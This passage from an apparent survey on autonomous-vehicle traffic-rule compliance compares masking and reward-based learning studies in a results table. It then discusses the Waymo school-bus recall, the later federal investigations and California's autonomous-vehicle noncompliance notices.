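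A more systematic approach is to work through the road network. *Methodology for Specifying and Testing Traffic Rule Compliance for Automated Driving* (Glatzki, 2023) divides the roads where a vehicle will operate into segments and uses the road environment to derive the constraints on behaviour in each one. The formal test criteria cover speed, lane boundaries, overtaking and "reservation", which concerns priority over a stretch of road. The method also uses fault trees to trace violations to possible causes in the vehicle's functions. Glatzki applied it to a prototype vehicle. A tester can use the resulting list of constraints to see which signs and priority rules no test has yet covered. The list is finite for a given area, but other road users can move in infinitely many ways.

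### Comparing the studies

The table brings together the main results from the earlier sections. "Not reported" means that the study gives no figure.

| Study | Method | Rules | Test set | Violations | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouton and colleagues | Masking | No collision | 10,000 simulated turns | No collisions; traffic rules not tested | 28.5 steps per turn, no rate |
| Krasowski and colleagues, motorway | Masking | Safe distance | highD | None; no at-fault collisions | 75.4% and 87.5% (97.1% and 95.0% without layer) |
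| Krasowski and colleagues, Aachen | Masking | Safe distance, speed limit, permitted directions | Three intersections | No at-fault collisions | 25.3–29.9% (44.4–75.0% without full layer) |
| Krasowski and Althoff, ships | Masking and reward | Six collision rules | 600 constructed encounters | 0 | 86.3% |
| Krasowski and Althoff, ships | Reward only | Penalty based on the same regulations | 600 constructed encounters | 2.24 per episode | 90.7% |
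| Krasowski and Althoff, ships | Masking and reward | Six collision rules | 49 recorded encounters | 0 | 78.2% |
| Krasowski and Althoff, ships | Reward only | Penalty based on the same regulations | 49 recorded encounters | 0.82 per episode | 84.7% |
| Peiss and colleagues | Reward and inputs | Safe distance, braking, speed limit | highD | Not reported | Higher than without rules |
| Talamini and colleagues | Reward | Three simple rules | Simulated road network | Not reported; fewer collisions | No individual goal |
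| Huang and colleagues | Critic in a planner | Three motorway rules, trained separately | highD | Not reported | Not reported |
| Bogdoll and colleagues | Reward with exception | No collision, stay in lane, stay on road | Blocked lanes in CARLA | Not reported | Below 100% |
| *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* | Planner without learning | 12 ranked specifications | 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios | Not reported | Not reported |

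Figures from the same study and test set can be compared, but a small test set limits what the comparison can show. In the recorded ship encounters, the policies with and without the layer differ by 6.5 percentage points in how often they reach the goal. Each of the 49 encounters accounts for about 2 points, so a few difficult ones could explain the difference.

Comparisons between studies are mostly meaningless because reaching a goal is a different task on the open sea, on a motorway and at an urban intersection. Violation figures are not comparable either, since the ship study counts rule breaches and the Aachen study counts only collisions.

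Five of the eight road experiments in the table have no figure for violations, including most of those that put traffic rules into the reward. None of the eight compares a reward with a safety layer for the same road rules, so the best evidence that a safety layer prevents violations better than a reward penalty comes from work on ships.

### Vehicles on public roads

Driverless taxis provide a different kind of evidence, because their violations are discovered through witnesses, cameras and the police. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that could illegally pass stopped school buses. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

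*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation that it had designed the software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including school buses. While a car was waiting for a bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and make it drive on. In effect, the rule to keep out of the way overrode the rule to wait. Waymo's explanation doesn't mention temporal logic, and its cars are not publicly known to use a temporal-logic layer.

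A test that only checks whether the car stops for a school bus would have missed this fault in many of these cars. The rule has to require that the car stay stopped *until* the bus has switched off its lights and retracted its arm, and the test has to run long enough to check this.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, one of them while a student was still in the road. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the fleet was driving 2 million miles a week and that Waymo knew of no injuries from the fault. The failure rate should be calculated from the number of stopped school buses the cars met, rather than from miles driven, which would make failures look very rare. The cars failed almost one time in ten if they met 200 stopped buses in Austin, but about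 one time in a thousand if they met 20,000.

Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT that updates completed by 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers at handling stopped buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). Checking that claim would require the failure rate per stopped bus for both the cars and human drivers. More incidents occurred in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened its own investigation.

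In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. The fix therefore did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty software had been in use for less than three months, while the period after the fix was about a year. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation.

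California has created an official record of such violations. Since July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, has allowed police officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic law while driving itself. Before then, officers could not issue a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. The notices can help regulators find faults like Waymo's, but they cover only what an officer has seen. To calculate a compliance rate from them, regulators also need to know how often each rule applied.
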